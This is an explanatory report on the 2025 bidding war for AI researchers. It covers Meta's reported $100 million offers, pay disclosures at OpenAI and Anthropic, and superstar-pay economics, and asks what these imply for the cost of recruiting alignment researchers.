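# What the 2025 bidding war for AI researchers implies for the cost of recruiting alignment researchers

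## How the 2025 pay offers became an argument about alignment research

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers away from its competitors. Press reports and a rival chief executive put some of its offers at $100 million or more. The offers soon became part of a debate about recruiting for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and checking whether they do. Charitable money funds much of this work outside the large AI companies, and some people who care about the field had been asking for years whether it could simply pay the world's most gifted scientists to join. Meta's offers appeared to set the price of doing so.

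The inference that people draw from the offers has five steps:

1. Meta offered some AI researchers about $100 million.
2. Research talent of the highest rank therefore costs about that much.
3. Alignment researchers of the same calibre therefore cost about that much too.
4. Charitable funders of AI safety cannot afford such people.
5. Creating new talent, for instance by raising human intelligence biologically, therefore looks like a better use of money than it did before.

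Different writers have argued for different parts of this chain, and each part needs its own kind of evidence. Press reports and company statements can establish what Meta offered. Judging whether an offer measures the price of talent requires labour economics and a record of who accepted and who refused. Data on what alignment researchers earn helps show whether that price applies to them, and budgets show what funders can afford. Estimates of how much enhancement would cost, and how long it would take, show whether creating talent is a serious alternative to hiring it.

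### Meta's summer of hiring

Meta started from a weak position. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, its latest large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), to a lukewarm reception from developers. Critics accused the company of publishing misleading scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later conceded to the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun was well placed to comment, but his account is a critic's, since he was leaving to found a start-up and had worked little on the language models since the first Llama.

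The hiring became public in June. On June 10, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had offered dozens of researchers pay packages of seven to nine figures. Two days later, *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) relayed rumours that Zuckerberg was recruiting at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto for a 50-person team devoted to "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks.

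That same day Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and that Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would join Meta. The deal is a poor guide to anyone's pay, though commentators often treat it as the cost of hiring Wang. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* that the investment valued Scale at more than $29 billion, so Meta received shares worth roughly what it spent. Those shares carried no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to move with Wang.

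The $100 million figure came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. He said on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had made "giant offers" to many of his staff, with signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly compensation above that. Nolan (2025), in *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, reported the remarks on June 18, along with Altman's assurance that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman had an obvious interest in making the offers sound extravagant and his staff loyal. In July Fortune (2025) noted that other reports disputed the signing bonuses, while agreeing that Meta was offering a great deal of money.

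On June 30 Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo to employees that Fortune (2025) published in full. The division would combine Meta's existing model, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang would lead it with Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub. The memo named eleven newly hired researchers. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the start-up Sesame. OpenAI responded by telling staff, in an internal memo quoted by TechSpot, that its leaders were "recalibrating" pay and talking around the clock to people with offers.

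These sums were small beside Meta's other spending. The company planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, and $100 million is about 0.15 percent of the lower figure. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that $100 million could be a reasonable price for a star at a company with a yearly profit of $62.4 billion. He was judging what a researcher is worth to Meta, and an employer without Meta's business could value the same person very differently.

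### What a package contains

A pay package is the salary, bonuses and stock an employer offers over the life of a contract. A signing bonus is a single payment for joining. Stock usually makes up most of a very large package, and it vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it on a schedule, often over four years. Someone who leaves early ordinarily forfeits any unvested stock. Two sources told Dotan (2025, *AI Talent Wars Bring Unprecedented Pay Packages as Meta Throws Down*) that Meta's offers that June, which ranged from $8 million over four years to $20 million a year, were largely in stock.

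The same headline number can therefore describe very different offers. One hundred million dollars could be a signing bonus, a yearly wage or the total of a four-year contract, which would come to $25 million a year. The number may also depend on events that nobody can promise. The most famous offer of 2025, to the researcher Andrew Tulloch, could have reached $1.5 billion only with top bonuses and exceptional stock performance, according to *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Tulloch refused the offer, joined Meta some months later on undisclosed terms, and announced his departure in September 2026.

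*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* notes that Meta's offers also included compensation for stock that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers. If a hypothetical researcher held $30 million of unvested stock at OpenAI and Meta offered $100 million over four years, the first $30 million would replace the forfeited stock. The remaining $70 million, or $17.5 million a year, would be payment for the move itself. A funder hiring a graduate with no unvested stock would not have to cover such a loss.

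### Who does alignment research

Alignment researchers design training methods that reward models for honest behaviour. They test whether a model acts differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking, and they study its internal computations for signs of its goals. Some of the work is mathematical or philosophical, but much of it involves experiments on large models, which require the same engineering skills as building them.

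These researchers have three kinds of employer. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable AI models, can pay in stock as well as cash. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley rely heavily on grants and can't offer stock. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute pay from public budgets. Charitable funders mostly pay for researchers at nonprofits and universities, but those employers recruit from the same pool as the companies.

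Zuckerberg's memo described each of Meta's eleven recruits by past achievements, and none of the descriptions mentioned alignment. They covered reasoning models, image generation, a voice mode, and the engineering that makes models run efficiently. The work closest to alignment was post-training, the stage at which developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a mass of text. Several of the recruits had worked on it, and alignment researchers study it too. One-line biographies cannot rule out that Meta would have paid as much for an alignment specialist, but the best-known evidence for a $100 million price concerns people who had built commercially valuable models.

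### Outside options and mission discounts

Two ideas from labour economics connect Meta's offers to the pay of someone at a nonprofit. An outside option is the best alternative a person has to the job in question, and it sets the least they will accept. A mission discount is the pay a person gives up to do work they value more. Together they give a simple rule:

lowest acceptable pay = value of the outside option − mission discount

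The 2025 offers raise the cost of alignment research only through people who could get such an offer and would take it. Suppose a researcher could earn $2 million a year at a frontier company but would accept $1.5 million less to work on alignment. A nonprofit can hire that person for $500,000. If Meta then offers $25 million and the researcher would still give up only $1.5 million, the nonprofit has to pay $23.5 million. If the researcher would turn down Meta at any salary, the nonprofit still has to pay only $500,000.

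The discount can also be negative. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, an online post about how AI safety could absorb a flood of new donations, raises the possibility that people who build powerful models enjoy that work more than they would enjoy safety research. They would want extra pay to switch. AI companies can also attract researchers with compute, the processing power that experiments need. In remarks quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Zuckerberg described having "the most compute per researcher" as a way of attracting the best people. Few nonprofits could offer as much compute, even if they matched the salary.

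### Earlier plans to buy genius

The idea of paying celebrity wages for alignment work predates Meta's offers. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposed a prestigious fellowship for people such as the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao. The opening offer was $5 million for a year's work, with sums of up to $1 billion conceivable. Colbourn compared this pay to salaries in sport and entertainment because AI research offered none as high when he drafted the plan in 2021 and 2022. He approached people and organisations who might have run the fellowship, but none agreed to do it.

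Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, had two objections to plans of this kind. The first was that money would not persuade such people to work on alignment. P., a pseudonymous contributor to the LessWrong forum who was drafting an email to Tao, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that every adviser he had consulted told him "you cannot pay people at the Terry Tao level" to work on problems that do not interest them. A commenter countered that the mathematician Abhinav Kumar had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund and that the Chinese company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. Colbourn, who cites the same cases, adds that the four medallists went on working close to their earlier research. An alignment funder would need to persuade researchers to change fields.

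The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did move into alignment research. The same commenter reported that Aaronson was provisionally willing to take a year's leave for alignment work for $500,000, and soon afterwards Aaronson announced that he would spend a year working on it at OpenAI. By Colbourn's account, a serious offer seems to have been enough, after readers of Aaronson's blog had asked what it would take. Although this is only one case and Aaronson had known about the problem for a long time, $500,000 is far less than $100 million.

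Yudkowsky's other objection would hold even if everyone accepted the money. He argued that people who become famous in fields where good results are quick to recognise may not do as well in fields where recognising them takes longer, and that the funders could not tell good alignment work from bad. Colbourn answered that somebody should run the experiment. That seems fair for a short fellowship at $5 million, but it is much harder to defend at $100 million.

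Meta's offers gave the old proposal a market salary. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* describes hiring, "in the most extremely optimistic world", 50 extremely talented people at $100 million a year each, to match Meta, and about 200 more junior people at $10 million each, for a total of $7 billion a year. The post presents this as a way to use money once better opportunities run out, and says it probably would not work well because the best employees already have plenty of money, many are loyal to their companies, and Meta did not seem to get much top talent this way. The estimate also assumes that $100 million is a yearly wage. If it were the total for a four-year contract, the 50 top hires would cost $1.25 billion a year instead of $5 billion.

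A disagreement about what one exceptional person can do underlies this argument. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, whose *Nature* article is the subject of the Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026), partly attribute such pay to a "myth of lone genius" that overlooks how much science depends on cooperation. Colbourn thinks alignment may be an exception because a lone thinker could find the solution, and only a small group would have to accept it and build it into the first system that needs it. If Sanders and Schneier's view also holds for alignment, funders lose little by being unable to hire stars.

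### Safety funders and human enhancement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is a safety funder, meaning that it gives money to reduce risks from advanced AI. It recommended $34.33 million in funding in its 2025 round, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). That is about a third of a single $100 million pay package.

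Human enhancement means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection or gene editing. It has begun to attract a small amount of AI safety funding. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", reasoning that greater intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI.

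The leading advocates of enhancement base their case on the limits of existing researchers' ability, not on their price. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues from the premise that nobody now alive can solve the philosophical problems that advanced AI raises in the time available. Its target is therefore people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. With some eight billion people alive, there is probably no such person to hire at any salary. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise suggests that cognitively enhanced researchers could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Meta's offers don't affect this argument, but they matter to a more modest one,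 in which new talent is a cheaper substitute for existing researchers.

That argument depends on what the new people would choose to do. The blogger tsvibt (2025), who works on enhancement, grants in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that many of them might build more powerful AI, but replies that a society which steers its cleverest members that way has a problem that itself needs more brainpower to solve. This reply does not help a funder who is comparing costs, because enhanced researchers would have outside options too. If frontier companies are still paying $100 million for exceptional ability by then, they will offer it to the people whose enhancement the funder paid for.

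## Press reports and company accounts of researcher pay

The argument from Meta's offers relies on the claim that Meta offered some AI researchers about $100 million. The contracts are private, so outsiders know about the largest packages from journalists' unnamed sources, a few recruits, and executives who were arguing with each other at the time. Company accounts are better evidence because public companies must disclose what they spend on staff. But the accounts give averages over a whole workforce, and readers can easily mistake the value of employees' accumulated stock for their yearly pay.

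### The dispute over signing bonuses

Altman's remark on *Uncapped* was ambiguous. Taken literally, it described a $100 million signing bonus plus yearly pay above that amount, for a total of over $200 million in the first year and over $100 million in each later year. The technology writer M.G. Siegler doubted that even a trillion-dollar company would pay an employee that much every year. He thought Altman more likely meant that the bonus and yearly pay together exceeded $100 million.

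Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a company-wide meeting on June 26, 2025, and an account of the meeting leaked to The Verge. "Sam is just being dishonest here," Bosworth told employees, according to Digitpatrox's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, a repost of The Verge's story. He said Altman had implied that Meta was making such offers to everyone, when they were for a very small number of senior leadership roles. He added that OpenAI was countering the offers and so helping to create the market Altman had described.

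Some recruits also denied the story. Lucas Beyer, a researcher whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI, said publicly that he had not received a $100 million signing bonus. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, concluded from a recruit's denial and Bosworth's comments that Meta was paying many millions but that nobody was getting a signing bonus of that size. Beyer had no obvious reason to defend Altman's number or to understate Meta's spending, but he could vouch only for the terms he knew.

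In a fuller version of his remarks reproduced by Siegler, Bosworth called Altman's claim "just a lie" but conceded that people in the leadership roles "do command a premium". He said the $100 million was "all these different things" and not a sign-on bonus. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report in which Bosworth was more explicit, telling employees that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) treated the meeting as confirmation of very large offers.

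The two executives therefore disagreed less about the sums than they appeared to. Meta seems to have offered a few people packages worth about $100 million, but there is only weak evidence that any of them included a signing bonus of that size. Bosworth was no more neutral than Altman, since he was speaking to thousands of Meta employees who might have wondered why newcomers were earning so much more than they were.

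### The largest reported packages

Wired reported the highest general range, up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, described such deals as a mix of salary, signing bonus and stock, with the stock often vesting immediately. These details deserve some caution because Fortune used generative AI for the first draft of Lutz's article before an editor checked it, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that Wired gave no source for the first-year figure. The $300 million figure is also the top of a range of offers, so it doesn't show how many people received an offer near that amount or whether any of them accepted.

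Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products), accepted a job at Meta. Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay him $200 million over several years, more than Apple paid anyone except its chief executive, Tim Cook. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Apple declined to make a counteroffer. Two of the world's richest companies therefore valued the same person very differently, or at least differed in how far they would stretch their pay scales to employ him.

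The New York Times reported a still larger package for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. Deitke turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, and accepted after Meta roughly doubled it to $250 million. The first offer was evidently well below the most that Meta would pay, and using it to estimate the cost of hiring him would have understated that cost by half.

Later accounts often don't distinguish an offer from a signed contract. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who left Meta that September after joining on a package reportedly worth over $1 billion. This appears to be Andrew Tulloch, whose final terms are unknown.

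Meta quoted much smaller numbers to most of the people it approached. Nolan reported that several candidates told Deedy Das, an investor at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, that Zuckerberg had mentioned a minimum of $2 million a year on calls. Dividing each package by its length in years makes these reports and the range from Dotan's sources comparable.

| Reported package | Terms | Simple yearly average | Status |
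|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Wired's range | Up to $300 million over four years | $75 million | Offer, recipients unnamed |
| Matt Deitke | About $250 million over four years | $62.5 million | Accepted |
| Ruoming Pang | About $200 million over "several years" | $50 million, if the term was four years | Accepted |
| Range from Dotan's sources | $8 million over four years to $20 million a year | $2 million to $20 million | Offers |
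| Minimum that Das heard about | $2 million a year | $2 million | Offers |

Even the lowest of these offers was generous by Meta's standards. Lutz put the highest base salary for a research engineer there at $440,000 and noted that stock and bonuses can bring total pay to two or three times base salary. At the highest base salary, that would be roughly $0.9 million to $1.3 million a year.

Few researchers received the largest offers. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman, asked on CNBC in August 2025 how many researchers the companies were fighting over, guessed that a "medium-sized handful of people" might find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. Even a generous count of the named recruits and reported offers comes to a few dozen people, and journalists had good reason to seek out the most spectacular cases. A survey of AI researchers' pay would also have to include people whose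 offers were too ordinary to reach the press.

### OpenAI's stock pay

OpenAI's accounts show that high pay extended beyond a few stars. Its stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). No major technology start-up in recent history had paid as much. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth of OpenAI's, after adjusting for inflation.

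The average implies a total of about $6 billion. Fore also gives stock pay as 46.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which would put revenue at about $13 billion. A company can sustain such a ratio because it pays in new shares, which uses no cash but leaves each existing shareholder with a smaller fraction of the company. A nonprofit would have to raise the whole $1.5 million in donations.

An average over 4,000 people is a poor guide to what any particular researcher earns. OpenAI also employs salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and a few enormous grants can raise the mean far above what most staff receive. In mid-2025, the pay website Levels.fyi put the average at $1.13 million a year, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers*. Levels.fyi relies largely on pay that workers choose to report, so its average may be too high or too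 low. By either figure, average yearly pay at OpenAI was roughly one or two million dollars, a small fraction of the offers that made headlines.

Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that stock grants for research scientists could run from $2 million to $4 million at a start-up raising its fourth major round of investment. If a grant of that size vested over four years, it would add $500,000 to $1 million a year to a salary.

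OpenAI was already paying to keep its best people before Meta's campaign began. Reuters reported that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity packages of more than $20 million to keep them from following Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, to his rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Nolan, who relayed that report, also repeated rumours that top OpenAI researchers earned over $10 million a year.

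After Meta's offers, OpenAI paid further retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and shortened the vesting schedule for new employees' stock options, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The people who received the bonuses also held unvested OpenAI stock that was rising in value, so comparing the bonuses alone with Meta's whole $100 million package would exaggerate how much money they gave up by staying.

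Faster vesting makes an offer more valuable to a new recruit, who can count on owning the stock sooner, but it also leaves that person with less to lose by moving to a competitor a year later. According to Nolan, Google DeepMind instead held some of its researchers to agreements not to join a competitor for six to twelve months after leaving, and paid their full salaries while they waited.

### Personnel costs in Anthropic's filing

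The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. US companies must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission before going public, and can be held liable if the document misleads investors. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and spent $1.7 billion on them in the third quarter. Kabir calculated an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year.

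That cost is higher than what employees take home. According to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, the $1.7 billion includes $1.1 billion of stock pay, and the rest covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and the company's own payroll taxes. At an annual rate, that is roughly $830,000 in stock and $450,000 in everything else per employee. An employee's cash salary is less than $450,000, because that figure also includes benefits and payroll taxes.

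Rapid hiring has the opposite effect, making the average cost per person too low. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it was still growing during the third quarter, its average headcount for the quarter was below 5,300, and the cost per person was somewhat above $1.3 million a year.

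Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. This charge cannot be part of the $1.7 billion, since it is larger. An employee who plans to donate may value the match highly when choosing an employer, but the money goes to charities and is not pay in the ordinary sense.

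As with OpenAI, the average combines researchers with all other staff, and the filing doesn't list alignment staff separately. Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only 15 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to 杨. A company in that position could raise researchers' pay much further if a competitor forced it to.

### Average equity and annual pay

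The public offering produced a far larger number. At the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic employees' stock awards were worth an average of $43.9 million per person. This is the value of the stock they held, not a salary, so it doesn't show that the typical Anthropic employee earned almost as much as Pang.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) sets out the calculation. It starts with two kinds of award. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, such as staying for a set period. The prospectus lists options on about 1.77 billion shares and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units:

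(1.77 billion + 1.03 billion) × $83 ≈ $232.5 billion

$232.5 billion ÷ 5,300 employees ≈ $43.9 million each

This measures wealth at one moment, not annual pay. The awards had built up over several years, and most of their value came from the rise in Anthropic's share price after the company granted them. Employees could exercise their options at an average of $2.91 a share and receive stock worth $83. Accounting rules generally set the cost of such an award at its estimated value on the grant date and spread that cost over the vesting period. The later increase is an investment return and is not included in the $1.7 billion.

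Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. This raised the average value of an employee's shares to about $51.4 million, from $43.9 million when the shares were priced. The paper gain of about $7.5 million per employee was almost six times an employee's average yearly cost to the company, and it came without any change in pay.

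The $43.9 million average also includes payment for work that employees have yet to do. About $16 million of it is restricted stock units, none of which had met their length-of-service condition by the day trading began. The calculation does not subtract income tax or the roughly $5.2 billion (about $1 million per person) that employees would have to pay to exercise all their options.

Employees also can't access all of the remaining wealth yet. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first trading day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The share price could fall a long way before they can sell the rest.

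The average is also far above the median. According to Cameron, the firm Hill.com estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that about 600 early employees held more than $100 million each. If the 2,800 are all current staff, they make up just over half of the workforce, so the median holding is only a little above $10 million. These estimates come from a model because Anthropic has not published the distribution of its awards. CNBC gave a lower count of at least 400 early hires above $100 million, according to Fore.

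For a nonprofit hiring from Anthropic, the most important part of this wealth is the unvested stock, which the employee might want the nonprofit to replace. Vested stock may even make the person easier to hire, since someone with $10 million in the bank can afford a lower salary.

### Turning a four-year package into a yearly figure

The packages Meta offered cause similar confusion, because the value of a stock package depends on how long the recruit stays and on the share price. Suppose a researcher joins a company for $100 million in stock that vests in four equal parts, one at the end of each year. The simple average is $25 million a year.

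The researcher might leave before all the stock vests. Nolan cites a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire that put retention at 64 percent for Meta and 80 percent for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure was the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company. If Meta's figure also describes roughly two years of service, about 80 percent of its employees stay from one year to the next, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

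With those odds, the researcher has an 80 percent chance of receiving the first $25 million, a 64 percent chance of receiving the second, 51 percent for the third and 41 percent for the fourth. If the share price stays the same, the expected total is:

$20.0 million + $16.0 million + $12.8 million + $10.2 million = $59.0 million

The $59.0 million should be divided by the expected time in the job rather than by four years, because a researcher who leaves early can earn money elsewhere for the rest of the period. If people who leave do so halfway through a year on average, the expected time is about 2.66 years. Expected pay is then $22.2 million for each year worked, not far below the simple average. At Anthropic's higher retention rate, it would be $23.6 million.

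The share price makes a bigger difference. In general, if *G* is the value of the stock on the day of the grant, *s* is the chance of staying from one year to the next, and *g* is the yearly change in the share price, then:

expected total = (*G* ÷ 4) × [*s*(1 + *g*) + *s*²(1 + *g*)² + *s*³(1 + *g*)³ + *s*⁴(1 + *g*)⁴]

The table applies this formula to the $100 million package, with an 80 percent chance of staying each year.

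| Share price | Total for someone who stays four years | Expected total | Expected pay per year worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 20 percent a year | $59.0 million | $37.0 million | $13.9 million |
| Stays the same | $100.0 million | $59.0 million | $22.2 million |
| Rises 20 percent a year | $161.0 million | $90.4 million | $34.0 million |

The same headline package can thus be worth $14 million or $34 million a year. The calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the decision to leave does not depend on the share price. Someone with a lot of unvested stock has a strong reason to stay, and a stronger one when the price rises. Retention among recipients of the largest packages could therefore differ considerably from Meta's average.

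Suppose the researcher instead receives the top package that Wired described, with $100 million on arrival and $200 million in three equal parts at the end of the second, third and fourth years. With a constant share price and the same odds of staying, the expected total is about $204 million, or $77 million for each year worked. That is slightly above the simple average of $75 million a year, because the researcher keeps the first payment even after leaving early. The figure would be lower if the contract required repaying part of that payment after an early departure, as is common with signing bonuses.

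A charitable funder that wanted to match one of these packages would be offering cash, which carries no share-price risk, so a cautious researcher might accept less than the expected value of the stock. A researcher who expected AI companies' shares to keep rising might demand more.

### Pay in 2026 and in China

Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes. Stock pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash pay for $510 million. Anthropic attributed both increases to the growth of its workforce, so they don't prove that individual researchers got large raises.

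The trend is clearer over a longer period. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's staff cost about $345,000 each per year, according to a New York Times estimate cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Anthropic's $1.3 million in 2026 is almost four times as much, before adjusting for inflation. The increase for researchers alone may have been greater, because DeepMind was then a small research laboratory and Anthropic is now a large business with many employees outside research.

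Pay has risen sharply in China too. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) summarises reporting by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, which used recruiters as sources. In late 2025 a large technology company offered to triple the salaries of core engineers at leading AI start-ups. The start-ups raised the engineers' pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) to keep them.

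By late 2026, packages of at least that size were routine for core specialists with three to five years of experience at DeepSeek, ByteDance's Seed team, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Recruiters said that a senior DeepSeek researcher would expect at least 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) to consider an outside offer. Both figures are for yearly packages of cash and stock. The $2.78 million is about a ninth of the yearly pay from a $100 million package spread over four years, which is $25 million.

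The Chinese figures are useful because they include specialists in post-training, whose skills overlap with those of alignment researchers. They suggest that a company can hire experienced specialists for $1 million to $3 million a year, at least in China. An American nonprofit could not assume it would pay the same, since American employers are bidding for its candidates. Recruiters are also not fully reliable sources, because they often earn a share of the salaries they negotiate and benefit when candidates and employers expect high pay.

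The competition in China has spread to new bidders while becoming more selective. Carmakers, pharmaceutical firms and industrial groups now compete for people who can apply AI in their businesses. Start-ups with about a dozen core engineers match or exceed the cash pay of the large technology companies and also offer equity, whereas they once would have asked recruits to accept less cash in exchange for stock options. But companies that made offers to middling candidates during the first rush now concentrate on graduates of top universities who went straight to leading AI laboratories and have delivered whole projects under commercial pressure. Packages of 10 million yuan are routine only within that group.

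## Economic theory of why the pay is so high and what it measures

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), Sherwin Rosen showed that in some markets small differences in ability produce very large differences in pay, which economists call the superstar effect. In such a market, a researcher who earns a hundred times as much as another may be only slightly better. If this effect explains much of what AI companies pay, Meta's offers are better evidence of the profits at stake than of the talent of the people Meta wanted.

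### The superstar effect

The effect depends on two conditions. First, one person's work must be able to reach a large market. A film actor performs once for an audience of millions, while a plumber can repair only one sink at a time. Second, quantity must be a poor substitute for quality. Someone who wants to hear a great singer won't be satisfied by hearing two ordinary ones. When both conditions hold, most of the money goes to the best performer, even if the runner-up is almost as good.

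American wage data fit this pattern. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Anson Ho's essay for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, compares high earners in several occupations with the median earner in each. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times the median for their occupation, compared with only 1.4 times for truck drivers.

A simple formula applies the idea to hiring:

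value of a better hire = size of the prize × proportional improvement in the result

Suppose a company expects its next AI model to earn $10 billion and needs one person to lead the work. A good candidate would cost $1 million. Another candidate is 1 percent better, meaning that the model would earn 1 percent more, or $100 million, under their direction. The company would gain by paying the better candidate anything up to $101 million. A 1 percent difference in ability could therefore lead to a hundredfold difference in pay.

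The value of that 1 percent depends entirely on what the employer has at stake.

| Prize | Value of a 1 percent improvement |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion |

The better candidate's pay also depends on the competition. If the next most eager employer had a $5 billion prize at stake, it would pay up to $51 million, and the first company would only have to beat that. With no second bidder, the candidate might get little more than $1 million.

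The ability gaps among AI researchers could still be large. A hundredfold difference in ability could also produce a hundredfold difference in pay, and an observer can't tell from pay alone which explanation is right.

Data on chief executives offer a better test, because public companies disclose what they pay them. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), built a model in which the most talented executives run the largest firms, where their talent has the greatest effect. The model builds on a standard equation from earlier research on how markets match people to jobs. In its simplest form, the equation is:

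*w*′(*n*) = *C* × *S*(*n*) × *T*′(*n*)

Here *n* is an executive's rank, *S*(*n*) is the value of the firm they run, and *C* is how strongly talent affects earnings. *T*′(*n*) and *w*′(*n*) are the differences in talent and pay between neighbouring ranks. The equation means that a firm pays for a slightly better executive until the extra pay equals the extra value. Total pay is the sum of these small increases in pay up the ranking.

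The two economists fitted the model to American data and found that replacing the 250th most talented executive with the most talented would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 percent, or $160 million at a company worth $1 trillion. Yet the top executive earns over 500 percent more than the 250th. The economists inferred the talent gap from pay and firm size without measuring talent, so they showed that a tiny gap is enough to explain the pay but did not prove that the gap is tiny.

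A later test supports the model. *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, by Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, reports that average firm value fell by 17 percent and executives' pay by 28 percent during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. Executives' talent presumably didn't fall and rise with their pay. But Gabaix and Landier describe their theory as one of average pay, not of outliers, and Meta's largest offers were outliers.

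### Applying the model to AI researchers

Epoch AI estimates that pay ranges from about $50,000 a year for a postdoc, a researcher in a temporary university post, to over $30 million for a superstar, roughly 600 times as much. Most researchers at frontier companies earn around $1 million. These estimates come from very different sources: government data for postdocs, Levels.fyi for ordinary company researchers, and news reports for superstars.

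The ladder compares different employers as well as different people. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by linking publication records to US Census data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. When researchers moved permanently from a university to industry, their earnings rose by 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia, though the move presumably didn't make them more able.

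Their figures for the highest earners suggest that pay in industry rose because the businesses that use AI research became much larger. In 2015 dollars, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the top 1 percent in academia went from $301,000 to only $392,000. Greater ability is an unlikely explanation, since the best industrial researchers would have had to become three times as able in twenty years while the best academics hardly improved.

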